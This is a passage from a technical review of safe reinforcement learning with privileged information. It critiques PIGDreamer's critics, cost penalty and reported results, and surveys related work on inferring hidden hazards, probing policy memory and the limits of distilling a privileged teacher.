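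6. A reward critic and a cost critic, which both receive s⁻ and s⁺, estimate the totals, including what would come after the 15 steps. The actor then changes to raise reward and reduce any excess cost.

The alignment loss in step 3 is

α KL(s* ‖ sg(s⁻)) + β KL(sg(s*) ‖ s⁻),

where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and sg means that training treats the term inside as fixed. The second part moves the camera state towards the oracle state. The first part moves the oracle state towards the camera state, which discourages it from holding details that the camera model cannot match. Informed Dreamer, an earlier method, instead asks the camera model to reconstruct the privileged data directly. Huang and colleagues argue that going through s* is more robust when the privileged data contain too much for the camera to recover.

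The oracle state requires a new image and new privileged data, and neither is available during imagination. Presumably s⁻ replaces the oracle state there, which would be another reason to align the two. The paper is inconsistent on this point because its text lists s* and s⁺ as the cost predictor's inputs, while its formulas list s* and s⁻.

Step 5 raises a more serious worry. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the two models share a starting point and an action, but each predicts its own next state. Suppose the hazard at the fork is on the left and the robot inspects during an imagined sequence. The camera model has no information about which lane is hazardous, so it predicts the reading "left" half the time and "right" half the time, while the privileged model keeps the hazard on the left. A policy that relies on the reading would then enter the hazard in half of these imagined episodes,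 and inspecting would appear useless. The tasks in the study involve reaching goals, pushing objects and pressing buttons, so this mismatch may have done little harm, although turning a camera to look for hazards is a mild form of inspection.

Huang and colleagues compared their procedure with nested latent imagination on three tasks. Theirs earned more reward on two tasks and had a lower cost on two, so neither procedure was clearly better.

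### The penalty on cost

PIGDreamer enforces the limit with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term to the usual penalty. Let Δ be the estimated cost minus the limit, λ the multiplier, and μ a second positive weight that never decreases during training. The penalty is

λΔ + (μ/2)Δ² if λ + μΔ ≥ 0, and −λ²/(2μ) otherwise.

The multiplier then becomes max(0, λ + μΔ).

In the first case, the penalty rises by λ + μΔ per unit of cost, which is also the multiplier's next value. The policy is therefore already penalized at the next round's rate, which should damp the swings of the plain rule. In the second case, the policy is so far below the limit that small changes in cost don't affect the penalty. For a robot that guesses a lane at the fork, Δ is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. With λ = 2 and μ = 1, the penalty is 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.88, and λ rises to 2.4.

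Because the penalty has a squared term, the result depends on whether the program averages the cost estimates before or after applying it. The printed objective applies the penalty to the estimate at each imagined state and averages afterwards. For the guessing robot, a privileged critic estimates a cost of 1 in half of the episodes and 0 in the other half, so Δ is 0.9 or −0.1. The average penalty is 1.005, whereas averaging the estimates first would give 0.88. The difference is μ/2 times the variance of the estimates, and this extra penalty makes the policy more cautious than the limit requires. The effect is probably negligible in PIGDreamer, because μ seems to start at about a millionth and the code may average first.

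Errors in the cost estimate itself may matter more, because the formulas also use this estimate to set the multiplier, and missed collisions would leave the multiplier too low. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already used a separate "penalty critic" to set the multiplier.

Learned cost predictors have been tested least on rare collisions. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) compares predicted with actual cost for simulated robots that incur a continuously varying cost for excess speed. It doesn't make this comparison for the sparse, irreversible casualties in its combat games, and it lists predicting such events as unfinished work.

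### The clairvoyant value

Huang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why privileged information should help. It compares two optimal values at a belief b. The first assumes that the true state is known at each choice:

V_asym(b) = Σₛ b(s) V*(s), with V*(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)].

The second has to choose one action for the whole belief:

V_sym(b) = maxₐ [Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V_sym(b′)],

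where b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. The theorem is that V_asym(b) ≥ V_sym(b) for every belief. The proof rests on a simple fact: choosing the best action separately for each state and then averaging can never do worse than choosing one action for all of them. It applies this fact to the present action and again to the value of what follows.

The theorem is correct, but V_asym is the clairvoyant value, the best achievable by a policy that sees the hazard. At the fork, that is a reward of 10 at zero cost, which no deployable policy can achieve. The inequality doesn't show that a policy that can't see the hazard can do any better, so it doesn't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that privileged training yields better policies.

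They also conclude that the critic needs fewer updates, because V* takes only one number per state. The exact value over beliefs can require a set of vectors that grows in one step from n to as many as |A| n^|Z|, where |A| is the number of actions and |Z| the number of observations. With three actions and two observations, one vector can become 3, then 27, then 2,187. V* is smaller because it is the solution to an easier problem, in which the state is known.

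Their claim about safety is that agents without privileged information underestimate risk. They get it by applying the same equations to cost, including the maximum over actions. This gives the highest cost that a policy could incur, as if the robot were trying to hit the hazard. A robot that knows the lane can hit it every time, while one that doesn't know can hit it only half the time. If the robot minimises cost instead, the inequality reverses:

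| Expected cost at the fork, without inspection | True state known | True state unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lowest possible, with the detour removed | 0 | 0.5 |
| A fixed policy that guesses a lane | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row applies to critics, because a critic estimates the cost of the current policy. For a fixed policy, the privileged values average to exactly the unprivileged value, as they do for a history-state critic. An unprivileged critic underestimates the cost in episodes where the hazard is in the chosen lane and overestimates it in the others, and these errors cancel. The underestimates may be the intuition behind the claim. A badly trained critic could still underestimate risk, for example if it was trained on too few collisions, but the theorem does not cover that case.

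If anything, the clairvoyant value is the more dangerous estimate, because it understates the risk of a policy meant to keep its cost low (second row of the table).

PIGDreamer avoids this mistake because its actual critics differ from the one in the theorem. They estimate the totals the current actor will collect, without taking a maximum over actions. They also receive the actor's input s⁻ along with s⁺, whereas the theorem's critic is a state critic, which is usually biased. The implemented design is closer to the unbiased critics of *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, so it has a better theoretical justification than the one its designers give.

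### Results on two benchmarks

Huang and colleagues tested PIGDreamer on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 2 per episode. A robot has to reach goals in three of the tasks, push an object in one, and press buttons in one. They did three training runs per task, each with 4 million simulator steps, and evaluated the resulting policies on ten episodes of 1,000 steps.

The most informative baseline is SafeDreamer, a similar world-model method without privileged information. Two other baselines, Scaffolder and Informed Dreamer, use privileged information but originally had no cost limit, so Huang and colleagues added a Lagrangian penalty to each. Informed Dreamer uses privileged data only as a reconstruction target for its world model. Scaffolder also gives the data to its predictors and critics, and trains an extra privileged actor to explore.

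In the combined Safety-Gymnasium results, PIGDreamer earned the most reward, and Huang and colleagues report that its cost was close to zero. Scaffolder and Informed Dreamer also beat SafeDreamer. LAMBDA, a camera-based method without privileged information, matched PIGDreamer's reward but exceeded the cost limit.

The second benchmark, Guard, used two simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each cell gives reward, then cost:

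| Method | Ant, 8 hazards | Ant, 8 "ghosts" | Humanoid, 8 hazards | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | 2.54 / 1.00 | 10.67 / 0.93 | 0.34 / 10.80 | 4.52 / 4.24 |
| Informed Dreamer | 1.32 / 0.03 | 10.09 / 2.54 | −1.60 / 10.72 | 3.27 / 4.43 |
| Scaffolder | 1.86 / 0.04 | 6.15 / 0.83 | 2.13 / 13.14 | 3.38 / 4.67 |
| PIGDreamer | 14.18 / 0.92 | 15.76 / 2.28 | 2.09 / 10.56 | 10.68 / 4.59 |

PIGDreamer's mean reward is 136% higher than SafeDreamer's, and its mean cost is 8% higher, but the results differ considerably across the three tasks. On the first task, PIGDreamer earned more than five times SafeDreamer's reward at a slightly lower cost. On the second, it earned about 48% more reward, but its cost was almost two and a half times as high, at slightly above 2. On the humanoid task, every method had a cost above 10, so this task dominates the mean costs. The published table has no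 error ranges, so it's hard to tell how stable these differences are.

Scaffolder is the result that counts most against privileged critics. Its critics and predictors had privileged information, but it had a lower mean reward and a higher mean cost than SafeDreamer. Huang and colleagues attribute this to an information gap that the agent couldn't make up for. A baseline that distilled a privileged teacher did even worse. Scaffolder also took 69% longer to train than SafeDreamer, while PIGDreamer took 28% longer and Informed Dreamer 10%.

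### Two sets of costs for the same tasks

Whether PIGDreamer meets its limit on Safety-Gymnasium depends on which of its published tables one reads. One table compares it with four methods that don't use a world model, and another compares it with distillation. They share four tasks, and PIGDreamer's own results differ between them:

| Task | Table with model-free methods (reward / cost) | Table with distillation (reward / cost) |
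|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 14.5 / 4.2 | 17.37 / 0.93 |
| PointButton1 | 9.6 / 12.5 | 5.97 / 2.01 |
| PointPush1 | 15.6 / 0.4 | 17.10 / 1.15 |
| RacecarGoal1 | 18.2 / 6.8 | 10.99 / 1.17 |

In the first table, PIGDreamer exceeds its cost limit of 2 on three of the four tasks, and its average cost is 6.0. In the second, it meets the limit on three tasks and exceeds it by 0.01 on the fourth. A third table, which compares imagination procedures, lists costs of 0.43 on CarGoal1 and 0.83 on RacecarGoal1, which agree better with the second table than with the first.

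Huang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Different checkpoints or multiplier settings could account for part of it, since on three of the tasks the higher cost comes with a higher reward, as it would in an ordinary trade-off. But on CarGoal1, the first table has both less reward and more cost. Chance also seems an unlikely explanation for that task, because the spread around the first table's cost of 4.2 is only 1.2.

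The comparison with model-free methods is also flawed because those methods trained with a cost limit of 25, while PIGDreamer's limit was 2. Their average costs of about 25 to 39 therefore don't show that PIGDreamer is better at staying within a limit. In the same table, for example, CPO averaged 28.3, which is 13% over its limit, while PIGDreamer averaged 6.0, which is three times its limit.

### Which part of PIGDreamer helps?

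The best evidence on the critics comes from an ablation in which Huang and colleagues removed the representation alignment but kept the privileged critics and predictors. This version did only marginally better than one with no privileged information, while the full method did much better. Huang and colleagues conclude that the critic's more accurate estimates guide the actor but aren't enough for a large improvement. The actor also needs a better internal summary of what the camera has seen.

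This result limits how much the critics can have contributed without alignment. They could still matter more with alignment, because no version combined alignment with ordinary critics to test this. The ablation also changed the reward critic, the cost critic and the predictors together, so it can't isolate the cost critic's effect. For example, a benefit from the cost critic could have been roughly cancelled out by harm from a predictor.

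The choice of privileged data also makes the results harder to interpret. The paper's only full list of this data is for a quadrotor task that doesn't appear in its results. Besides the positions of hazards and the goal, the list includes the robot's velocity, acceleration and rotation, and its last three actions. Many real robots can measure most of these themselves. Some of PIGDreamer's advantage over a camera-only method may therefore come from information about the robot's own motion, which engineers could supply with an ordinary sensor.

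PIGDreamer did no better than SafeDreamer on PointButton1, so Huang and colleagues trained an agent that could use the privileged information directly, and it did no better either. They infer that this information adds nothing useful in a task with moving objects. But an agent can also fail to benefit from useful information because the task is hard to learn. If the privileged data for this task resembled the quadrotor list, it may also have left out the moving objects, which would be the most important thing to know.

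The marginal effect of the critics is surprising compared with the results of studies that measure only reward. In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026), a policy without memory scored 4.8% under thruster faults when trained with an ordinary critic and 66.4% when trained with a critic that knew the true faults. Adding memory to the policy raised the second score only to about 70%. The best policy with memory but no privileged critic scored 4.0%. Since the memoryless policy couldn't gather evidence about the fault over time, it probably learned a way of flying that copes with many faults.

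Privileged critics improved learning in two robot manipulation studies. In *SimToolReal* (2026), which trains a robot hand to use tools, removing the privileged critic severely slowed learning across five runs. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) kept the actor the same and replaced the privileged critic with one that received only the actor's inputs. The privileged version needed fewer samples to learn and succeeded more often in simulation. The constraint in that study keeps the policy near behaviour it has already learned and is not a cost limit.

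The difference may arise because SafeDreamer and PIGDreamer already have a world model that summarises the past. If the true state helps a critic mainly because it is an easy feature to learn from, as Baisero and Amato conjecture, it should help less when a good summary is already available. Alternatively, cost may be harder to improve than reward because collisions are rare. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that would distinguish these explanations.

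### Critics that see the whole team

Research on training robot teams may also provide evidence. Engineers often train these teams with centralised critics, which receive information from every agent, and then let each agent act on its own observations. Its teammates' observations are privileged information because the critic receives them but the agent does not.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) come closest to a direct test in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty κ on any cost above the limit. They prove that this gives the same solution as the constrained problem if κ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. At the fork without inspection, any κ of 8 or more would be large enough, because taking a lane more than 20% of the time would then add at least as much penalty as reward.

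In the team version, agents with memory have to reach their destinations without colliding with each other. Zhang and colleagues trained each agent with reward and cost critics that received only its own observations, and compared this with centralised critics that received every agent's observations. The centralised version earned more reward and kept more strictly to the cost limit. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one task, is reported as learning curves, and reflects a change to both critics at once. The centralised critics also received the agents' combined observations rather than the simulator's state, so a hazard that no agent could observe would have been missing from their input.

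Most other constrained team studies use a centralised critic without testing its effect. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the cost critic receives the global state and both vehicles' actions, while each vehicle acts on a local observation. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) defines even the policies on the global state, so its formulation has no hidden hazards. The ablation in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* removes the cost critic and the multiplier together, so it shows the value of having a constraint at all rather than the value of the critic's inputs. In one combat scenario, the version with both ended with two to three fewer casualties.

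Single robots with a cost limit now use the same design. *MUJICA* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trains a wheeled, four-legged robot that has no camera and can climb a one-metre platform. One of its constraints counts motors that exceed their torque limit, and another counts collisions of the thighs and calves. Both the reward critic and the constraint critic receive privileged data such as contacts and the distance from the wheels to the ground. But the policy also receives estimates of those two quantities, from a network trained to infer them from recent sensor readings. As with PIGDreamer, the robot's success can't be credited to the critics alone, because the policy also has a better representation.

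*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026), a study of teams, suggests that how a program assigns cost can matter more than what its critic sees. In one task, three robots push a package past obstacles, and the whole team incurs a cost if the package comes too close to one. The method differentiates through the simulator's physics to calculate how strongly each robot's action affected the worst moment of the episode, then divides the cost in proportion. If the cost is 0.3 and the shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, the three robots receive costs of 0.72, 0.09 and 0.09, which still average 0.3. This cost signal is also privileged, but the privileged information enters through the cost value.

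With one obstacle, the results over six training runs were:

| Method | Kept the package clear | Reached the goal and kept it clear |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian baseline with centralised critics | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| Equal shares of cost | 74.4% | 0.2% |
| Shares based on influence | 82.0% | 35.6% |

The last two rows use the same definition of the team's cost. With equal shares, the robots mostly avoided the obstacle by failing to deliver the package. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the cost according to influence gives a biased estimate of the original cost gradient, but it did much better here than dividing it equally. The multiplier still responded to the team's undivided cost, so the bias didn't affect how the cost was measured against the limit. The task is only a weak test of hidden hazards because each robot observes all the obstacles and both of its teammates.

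The Guess Game in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers the opposite case, in which the right choice depends entirely on information the agents lack. Two agents each receive a random binary observation and choose one of two actions, but neither observation is enough to determine which action is better. A centralised critic receives both observations, which are enough to distinguish good choices from bad ones. Even so, in 40 runs per method, agents trained with it did not reach the best joint outcome. An agent's own critic correctly gave every action a value of 0. The centralised critic's values also averaged 0 but varied with the teammate's observation, so the extra information only made the updates noisier. The game has no cost limit, but a robot that has to guess a lane at the fork also lacks the information it needs to choose well.

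## What can the policy learn about hazards it cannot see?

A policy that can't see a hazard may still learn to infer where it is from cues in its history, to be as cautious as the frequency of hazards in the simulator warrants, or to take actions that reveal it. The training signal determines which of these the policy learns, out of those the environment makes possible. But no training signal can lower the expected cost of a single choice below the minimum allowed by the policy's belief about the hazard.

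### The limit that no training signal removes

Suppose the policy has belief b and makes one choice, where action a costs c(s, a) in true state s. The lowest expected cost available is

minₐ Σₛ b(s) c(s, a),

because the policy has to pick one action for all the states that its history leaves possible. Someone who sees the state can pick a different action in each one, and achieves

Σₛ b(s) minₐ c(s, a).

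At the fork with the detour removed and no inspection, either lane has an expected cost of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If the policy knew the true state before choosing, its expected cost would be 0. The difference of 0.5 is the value of perfect information about cost.

Privileged critics, extra prediction losses and teachers all change how the policy turns histories into actions. They add nothing to the history that the deployed robot will have, so they can't reduce the expected cost below 0.5. An additional observation can reduce it. For example, if a free sensor reading identifies the hazardous lane correctly 80% of the time, avoiding that lane lowers the expected cost to 0.2, a reduction of 0.3 out of a possible 0.5.

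With a multiplier of λ, this saving is worth 0.5λ in reward, so inspecting is worthwhile once λ exceeds 2. If the detour is put back, the robot can reach zero cost without knowing anything, so the value of perfect information about cost alone is 0. But under the limit of 0.1, the information would still raise the reward from 6.8 to 10, a benefit that a designer who looks only at cost would miss.

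### Inference, caution and finding out

A policy can infer a hidden hazard only if the hazard changes the probabilities of what the policy observes. At the fork, a policy with the 80% accurate reading can follow it half the time and take the detour otherwise, which earns 8 at a cost of 0.1, compared with 6.8 without the reading. The training signal must also penalize the hazard, which the exact cost does as long as λ is above zero.

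The cue must also stay useful until the robot acts. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) trains a robot to defend an air-hockey goal even when it loses track of the puck. When the robot lost track for 400 milliseconds, a policy with a simple linear memory came within 0.1 percentage points of its teacher's save rate. The puck moves predictably while hidden, and according to the paper, the task is likely to be harder when the hidden object can change its behaviour unseen. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that in highly random environments, old observations may stop helping to estimate the state, whatever kind of memory the policy has. A good memory is therefore enough for a parked forklift, but much less useful for a person who walked behind a shelf ten seconds ago and may have changed direction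 since.

Caution needs no cue at all. The limit in a constrained POMDP, as Ho and colleagues define it, applies to the expected cost from the initial belief, so the policy's caution follows from how often the simulator produces hazards. Suppose that the fork without inspection has a hazard in only some episodes, equally often in each lane, and the robot can't tell which episodes these are. The best policy under the limit of 0.1 is then:

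| Training episodes with a hazard | How often the policy takes a lane | Cost in training | Cost if every real fork has a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 100% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

All three policies look equally safe in training. A simulator with biased hazard placement causes a similar problem. If the hazard is on the left in 90% of training episodes, a policy that always goes right has an average cost of 0.1. In a building where the hazard is on the right 90% of the time, the same policy would have an average cost of 0.9. Better critic inputs wouldn't help, because the policy is correct for the simulator it was trained in.

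To learn about a hidden hazard, the policy needs an action that changes what the robot will observe and a later choice that can use the result. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines the value of such an action as its expected return minus that of the best alternative. At λ = 8, inspecting has an expected return of 9, while guessing and the detour each have 6, so the value of inspecting is 3. The paper also explains why planning programs underuse actions that gather information. These actions delay the reward, so the planner tries them in fewer simulations, and their benefit appears only in simulations that later use the information well. Trial-and-error training has the same difficulty, as with the fork policy that inspects and then guesses anyway.

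Searches with several steps can be harder still. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves that the value of information is not submodular, so a later observation can add more than an earlier one did. If a robot has to open a door and then look behind it, opening the door may reveal nothing by itself, and training that gradually drops unhelpful actions could drop that step before the robot looks. A critic that gets both the state and the history can credit the whole sequence, as it did in Heaven-Hell, but only after the policy has tried it.

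### Getting hidden quantities into memory

Ordinary training already stores some information about hidden state in a policy's memory. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of each action, using reward alone. In one task, an agent sees at the start which way to turn at the end of a long corridor. They measured the mutual information, in bits, between the network's memory and the belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the agent's history. It rose as the agents improved. When they added irrelevant hidden variables that drifted at random, the memory lost information about those variables during training.

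Under a cost limit, this selectivity could cause the memory to lose the hazard's position. At the fork, both lanes earn 10, so the position affects the objective only through λ times the cost. While the measured cost stays below the limit and λ is zero, remembering the position does not improve the objective.

Auxiliary prediction adds a more direct signal. During training, a decoder predicts a hidden quantity, such as the hazard's position, from the policy's memory. Minimizing the prediction error adjusts both the decoder and the memory, so the policy learns to remember whatever improves the prediction. Engineers can discard the decoder at deployment.

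The method fails when the observations so far contain no information about the quantity. Suppose the decoder at the fork has to output −1 for a hazard on the left and +1 for one on the right. Before inspection, the output with the smallest average squared error is 0, which wrongly places the hazard between the lanes. A decoder that outputs probabilities does better, because it can learn 0.5 for each lane. Its average loss still can't fall below ln 2, or about 0.69, because no memory of the available observations can predict the lane better than chance. After inspection, the minimum loss is 0, and storing the result helps reach it. The loss doesn't train the policy to inspect, though, because it trains the memory and not the choice of actions.

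In *Reinformed Dreamer*, Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues (2026) identify this problem in Informed Dreamer, one of the methods compared with PIGDreamer. Informed Dreamer turns each observation into a short code, adds the code to its memory, and trains a decoder to reconstruct the privileged information from both. If the observation reveals nothing about that information, neither can its code, and the decoder learns only an average. The researchers call this mismatch the information gap. It doesn't harm reward prediction, because training needs only the average reward, but it leaves the world model with a poor representation of what might be there unseen.

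Their remedy, latent guidance, uses three connected networks:

- A privileged encoder produces a code from the memory and the privileged information, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the information from this code.
- A network called the prior learns to predict that code from the memory alone.
- An ordinary encoder, which gets the memory and the new observation, learns to match the prior. Only this encoder supplies codes at deployment.

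With z for the memory, i for the privileged information and o for the observation, the guidance comes from two penalties:

KL(privileged code given z, i ‖ prior given z) + KL(ordinary code given z, o ‖ prior given z).

The prior can fit the privileged codes only if the memory holds information that predicts them, so training pushes that information into the memory. Because the codes are discrete, the prior can give equal probability to "hazard left" and "hazard right" instead of predicting a hazard in the middle. This represents the robot's uncertainty more accurately, but it doesn't help the robot choose a lane. PIGDreamer's representation alignment has the same limit.

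Lambrechts and colleagues tested Reinformed Dreamer on three groups of tasks, with five runs each. In the first group, the agent gets noisy altitude readings on a mountain, while training also uses its exact position and orientation. In the second, the agent observes how fast its joints move but not where they are. The third consists of memory tasks and games. Reinformed Dreamer matched or beat both Informed Dreamer and the version without privileged information in all but four environments. It took about 20% longer to train than those two, whereas Scaffolder took roughly 80 to 120% longer. The gains fit the theory in at least the first two groups, where the observations contain some information about the hidden quantity. None of the tasks had costs, so we don't know how well the method represents rare hazards.

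A hidden motor fault leaves a strong trace, because the joint stops going where the controller sends it. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a 68-kilogram four-legged robot to keep walking after a motor loses power. The critic compresses privileged data, including which joint has failed, into 32 numbers, and an extra loss trains the actor to reproduce these numbers from its recent sensor readings. Removing the extra loss lowered the reward. Using one past reading alongside the current one greatly improved both the reward and how closely the actor's numbers matched the critic's, while longer histories added little.

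Gravina and colleagues take this as evidence that two consecutive readings are enough to infer the privileged summary. But that summary also includes quantities that the actor's sensors measure directly, and joint velocities, which the actor can estimate by comparing two joint positions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better velocity estimates rather than from diagnosing the fault. Testing separately whether the memory identifies the failed joint would settle this.

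### Teaching robots to look before acting

The best real-robot evidence that privileged values can teach a policy to look comes from *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, a 2025 study by Hu, Wang and colleagues. Their method of weighted copying, asymmetric advantage-weighted regression, maximises

E[exp(A(s, z, a) / β) log π(a | z)],

where z is the policy's memory, s is the true state or readings from extra sensors, and β sets how strongly the weights favour good actions. The advantage A(s, z, a) says how much better action a is than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. Only the critics that calculate A receive s.

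Hu and colleagues present a theorem that this objective solves the standard problem of finding the policy with the highest average advantage among those close to the old one. The proof lets the policy depend on s, solves that easier problem, and then finds the closest policy that doesn't depend on s. That policy doesn't generally solve the original problem. A policy that never sees s can benefit only from an action's average advantage, so the correct weight is the exponential of the average, exp(E[A | z, a] / β), not the average of the exponentials. They prove that the two weightings differ, but treat this as a point in favour of theirs.

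The difference matters for hazards because exponential weights increase more after good luck than they decrease after equally bad luck. At the fork without inspection, with λ = 8, going left is worth 10 or 2, depending on the hazard, and the detour is worth 6. Going left also averages 6, so a correct update would leave the policy unchanged. But if the policy goes left 20% of the time and otherwise takes the detour, the privileged weights with β = 4 average 1.34 for going left and 1.02 for the detour. The update raises the probability of going left to about 25% and the expected cost from 0.1 to 0.12. A larger β shrinks the error, and in a constrained version the multiplier would counteract it.

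The objective may still work well in practice because privileged critics are easier to train. Hu and colleagues also show that a critic whose only input is the memory can learn wrong values when it uses one-step lookahead, which is an instance of the aliasing problem. Their experiments compare the method with an otherwise identical version without privileged critic inputs, and with behaviour cloning, which copies successful recordings without a critic.

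The experiments covered three simulated tasks and five real ones. In one simulated task, the robot has only a wrist camera and gets a reward only for picking up an object that may start out of view. The policy trained with privileged critics learned to scan the table and reached 100% success. A policy distilled from a privileged teacher levelled off at 80% because it headed for the middle of the table and missed objects in the corners.

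In a real-world task, a small robot arm picks up a piece of candy using only the candy's starting position and its own joint positions, so it has to tell from its gripper whether it has caught anything. Privileged critics also get the candy's current position from a camera. Over 40 trials per method, the arm lifted the candy in 89% of trials with privileged critics, 55% with ordinary critics and 41% with behaviour cloning. The policies trained with privileged critics often tried again after a slip.

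The other four real tasks involve finding a toy on cluttered shelves with a wrist camera. Once an object detector finds the toy, control passes to π₀, a general-purpose robot policy that does the grasping. The table gives the percentage of trials in which π₀ then grasped the toy:

| Task | Privileged critics | Ordinary critics | Behaviour cloning | Fixed search of every spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
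| Bookshelf, toy pineapple | 44 | 0 | 20 | 44 |
| Bookshelf, toy duck | 44 | 17 | 17 | 22 |
| Bookshelf and cabinet | 40 | 10 | 15 | 45 |
| Two bookshelves and cabinet | 50 | 40 | 15 | 30 |

The paper reports 18 trials and standard errors of 11 to 17 points for the first column, so the smaller differences mean little. The fixed search was about as good on two tasks, but it took roughly three to seven times as many steps to find the toy. π₀ alone succeeded in 10 to 33% of trials. The result in the last row also depends on good demonstrations. With recordings of mixed quality, the method with privileged critics fell to 20%, below the fixed search.

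The shelf tasks provide limited evidence about hidden hazards for two reasons. The robot earns reward for getting the toy into a good position in the camera image, so looking is the goal of the task rather than a means to something else. The critics' privileged input is an outline of the toy in the wrist image, which exists only when the toy is already in the camera's view. The simulated scanning task is closer to a hidden hazard because its critics get the true position and its reward comes only at the end. But no task had a cost limit, and looking in the wrong place only wasted time.

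The cost signal would matter more for the method in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026). This method trains a student to match a privileged teacher's actions in situations that follow the student's own failed attempts. With three doors and one goal, a student that has tried door A sees the teacher go to B or C, so it learns to try one of those next. The student learns to search by elimination even though the teacher never searches. In ten trials on a real robot arm that had to find a cube using only its joint angles and gripper position, the method raised success by 40 percentage points over plain copying.

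At the fork, the same approach would mean finding the hazard by driving into it. The teacher always takes the clear lane and never inspects, so its actions can't teach the student to inspect. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when the needed information lies outside the teacher's behaviour, and that the student may explore unsafely. They suggest adding explicit constraints and safety filters.

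### Testing what the policy has learned

A low average cost is consistent with any of these responses, and with a mistake that leaks the simulator's hidden state into the policy's input, but several simple tests can tell them apart.

Probing shows whether a policy's memory contains the hazard's position. Engineers freeze the policy, record its memory over many episodes, and train a small model to predict the position from those recordings. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) probes a drone policy's memory for quantities that include the distances to intruders. It fits a linear probe on 250 simulation seeds and tests it on 250 others. The score is 1 minus the squared error in standardised units, so perfect prediction scores 1 and always predicting the average scores about 0. The study also fits separate probes for normal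 and interrupted flights, because a probe that works on one may fail on the other even when the information is still in memory.

The probe has to target the hazard itself. In the corridor task of Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, a complete belief contains 6.67 bits, of which 5.67 describe the agent's position along a 50-step corridor and only 1 describes which way to turn. A memory could therefore score highly on a probe of the whole belief without recording the turn, which decides success. At the fork, the probe's predictions should be compared with the belief. Before inspection, the probe should be right no more than 50% of the time, and higher accuracy means that information about the hazard has leaked.

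A successful probe still doesn't show that the policy uses the information. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) tests this by transplanting one agent's memory into a second agent after the first has finished navigating. Its results indicate that the agents build and use maps, although they can sense only their own motion. Both these agents and the corridor agents trained without a cost limit. PIGDreamer trains constrained policies, but its main experiments include no memory probe, so they don't show whether alignment helped the robot's memory locate hazards or do something else, such as track the robot's own speed.

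Engineers can test directly for leaks by recording a sequence of observations, moving the hidden hazard in the simulator, and feeding the policy the same observations again. Its action probabilities should be identical. Any difference means that the policy receives the hazard's position through some input that the deployed robot won't have, such as a collision flag or a list of objects sorted by distance. If the simulator instead generates new observations after the move, a difference could come from a legitimate cue or from a simulator artifact, such as a starting position that depends on the hazard's position.

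The one-step limit gives a cruder check for leaks. When the robot must take a lane without inspecting, its true expected cost is 0.5. An average cost of 0.35 over 100 episodes would be three standard deviations too low, and a leak would be the obvious explanation. PIGDreamer's main experiments don't include a moved-hazard test, and the test doesn't seem to be routine for constrained policies, even though it requires no extra training.

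Varying how often hazards occur shows how much a policy relies on their frequency in the simulator. Engineers can test a finished policy at several frequencies, or train new policies at each and see whether their behaviour changes as in the table above. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) is the closest published test on safety-constrained policies. It changes hidden physical properties to values outside the training range, and its method, which infers these properties during operation, had fewer violations than the baselines. This supports inference under a cost constraint, but these properties affect how the robot moves and so leave evidence at every step, while a hazard around a corner may leave none.

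Removing the cue shows whether the policy depends on it. If a coin toss replaces the inspection result at the fork, the cost of a policy that inspects and follows the result will rise from 0 to 0.5. The cost will not change for a policy that inspects but ignores the result, or for one that takes the detour most of the time. Safety-Gymnasium's memory task provides a version of this test for constrained policies, because its hazards fade from view but stay in place. A useful comparison would run the same policy with its memory intact and with its memory erased after the hazards fade. PIGDreamer's main experiments include neither run.

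## Where does copying a privileged teacher fail?

Copying fails where the teacher's choice depends on something the student can't infer from its history. The student learns the average of what the teacher does across the situations it can't tell apart, and this average can be dangerous even when each of the teacher's actions is safe. The student also never learns actions that only an uncertain robot needs, such as inspecting first. More training data fixes neither problem. But where the student can infer what the teacher knows from its history, copying is often a faster and steadier way to train.

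### The teacher and its copy

Suppose engineers train a teacher that sees the hazard's position at the fork, then distil it into a student. The teacher takes the clear lane every time, which earns 10 at zero cost. A common training loss for the student is cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action. The student always reaches the fork with the same history, but the teacher goes left in half of the episodes and right in the other half. If the student goes left with probability q, its average loss is

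−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q),

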